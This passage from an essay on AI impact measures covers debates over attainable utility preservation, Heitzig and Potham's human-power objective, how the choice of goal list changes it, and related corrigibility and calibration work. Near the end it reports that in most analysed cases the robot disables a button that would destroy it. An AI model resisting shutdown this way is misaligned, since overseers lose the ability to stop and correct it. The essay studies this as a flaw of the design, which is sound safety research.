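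Armstrong thought designers would need only some human preferences, not a complete theory of human values, because people with very different values can often agree that an action has little impact. A commenter suggested inferring from the world a set of high-level features, such that agents like us seem to pursue simple functions of them, and penalising irreversible changes to those features. This is close to choosing a reference machine on which human goals have short programs. Another participant said that impact measures don't have to be value-agnostic if they need less information about preferences than learning human values in full. Armstrong replied that in that case they fully agreed.

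Turner accepted one participant's summary of the objection, that a value-agnostic measure can't tell valuable water from ordinary water, but he said there was a deeper disagreement about what needs doing. Losing the bathwater may be acceptable if the aim is only to prevent an AI from taking over, but it is harder to accept if the aim is a robot that cleans someone's house.

### Objective, safe and useful

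Shah had made a more general claim in 2018. He wanted an impact measure to be objective (independent of values) and safe (preventing every catastrophic plan), while still letting the AI do useful things. He believed no measure could meet all three demands.

An impact measure can easily meet two of the three criteria of objectivity, safety and usefulness. Shah's flat penalty is objective and safe, but it makes the agent useless. A penalty of zero is objective and leaves the agent free to be useful, but it also allows catastrophic actions. A list of well-chosen goals might make an agent both safe and useful, but the measure would then depend on the values of the people who chose them.

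Shah said he hadn't proved the claim. He argued that impact and value are very different, so a rule based only on impact will forbid some things we want or allow some we don't. One example was designing a robot to care for the elderly. He thought AUP would either fail to produce the design or allow some other plan that leads to catastrophe, since a good enough design might help people build a dangerous AI. He also noted that an AUP agent couldn't save us from an asteroid, even if it knew we wanted it to.

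Turner replied that AUP is value-agnostic by design, but that people's approval makes it moderately aware of values. He also thought it was far too early to declare the problem impossible. He had worked on AUP for two months, people had believed similar things about earlier difficulties, and he doubted that he had spent more than five minutes on ways to make the measure less strict.

The second reply is fair, and in response Shah softened his claim to say only that anyone who proposes an impact measure should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. In the first reply, Turner conceded more than he seems to have intended. As Shah pointed out, the more the measure relies on approval, the less value-agnostic it is. Turner answered that AUP doesn't need value-learning as an input. This is true, but an agent that avoids harm because it predicts people's reactions still depends on their values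 and on its ability to predict those reactions. In a separate comment under Barnett's overview, the one in which he gave up his own list as a guide, Turner wrote that he thought Shah's three demands were "about right".

### Measuring human power over a list of goals

Some researchers have recently accepted that the measure should be about people and chosen a set of goals for them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI whose only objective is to maintain and increase what humans can achieve. This avoids Shah's worry about an AI that never helps, because making people more capable advances the AI's objective. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. The AI doesn't try to learn which goal anyone has, because human goals change and observers can't reliably identify them.

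If C(g) is the probability that a person would attain goal *g*, lowered a little for delay, that person's power is

    power = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a sum of 4 × 1/4 = 1 and so zero bits.

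In a small gridworld, researchers trained a robot to increase the power of a human who was stuck behind a locked door. The list of goals contained every open cell of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, without guessing where the human wanted to go. But the runs differed only in their random seeds and all used the same list of goals, so the experiment doesn't show how much the result depends on that list.

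*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) justifies the formula with axioms. A "coverage" axiom requires every state to belong to at least one goal. Under a "neutrality" axiom, a person's power depends only on how many goals they can attain to each degree, not on which goals these are. Under another axiom, adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that one can read the formula as assuming a uniform prior over the goals on the list.

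The axioms determine how to add up the goals but not what counts as one goal. Suppose a person is in a hall, and a robot can open the door to either the garden or the library, but not both. The library's books can be arranged in 15 ways. One list has three goals: being in the hall, the garden or the library. If we ignore the small reduction for delay, the person has two attainable goals whichever door the robot opens, which gives one bit of power. A second list replaces "being in the library" with 15 goals, one for each arrangement of the books. Opening the garden door still gives one bit, but opening the library door now gives log2(16), or four bits. Both lists satisfy coverage, and the formula treats all goals on each list alike. Yet the robot is indifferent between the doors under the first list and strongly prefers the library under the second.

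Heitzig and Potham seem aware of this. They advise against making every state a goal, partly because such a list would cause problems when someone refines the model of the world. They hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. In the later paper, they warn that a poor choice of potential goals could lead to "wishful thinking" by the AI, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. They also mention an alternative version that doesn't require choosing the list separately. The paper analyses simple situations mathematically and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

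In most of the cases that Heitzig and Potham analyse, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because people have more power with its help than without it, though it usually leaves a pause button working. AUP was designed to avoid this drawback, and would penalise an agent for making itself harder to stop.

One can also measure human power without a list of goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies AI assistants that help one person at the expense of a bystander, and measures the harm as a loss of the bystander's "empowerment", an information-theoretic quantity that is roughly the number of bits by which a person's actions can control what happens next. Empowerment has the same problem with the library. When the result of each action is certain, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states they can choose among, so it rises if arrangements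 of books are counted as different states. Turner and colleagues had already criticised empowerment for depending too much on how one encodes the agent's actions.

Other researchers have kept AUP's penalty and left the goals to the designers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar penalty as one part of an agent that is meant to accept correction. Its proofs assume only that the goals are diverse enough. This gives the guarantee a useful kind of independence from the goal prior, but the size of the penalty still depends on which goals are chosen. Penalties computed from two diverse lists of goals can rank a pair of actions differently if each action affects some goals more than the other does.

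*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also starts from AUP with a finite set of goals that the designer supplies. It lists three weaknesses of the original method: the agent has to compute how well it could do on every goal, designers have no principled way to set the strength of the penalty, and nothing guarantees how often the agent will break a safety limit. To address these, it allows other scores in place of attainable utilities and calibrates the strength of the penalty. Calibration can correct a penalty that is too weak or too strong overall, but like the delivery robot's budget on machine V, it can't correct one that ranks two actions in the wrong order.
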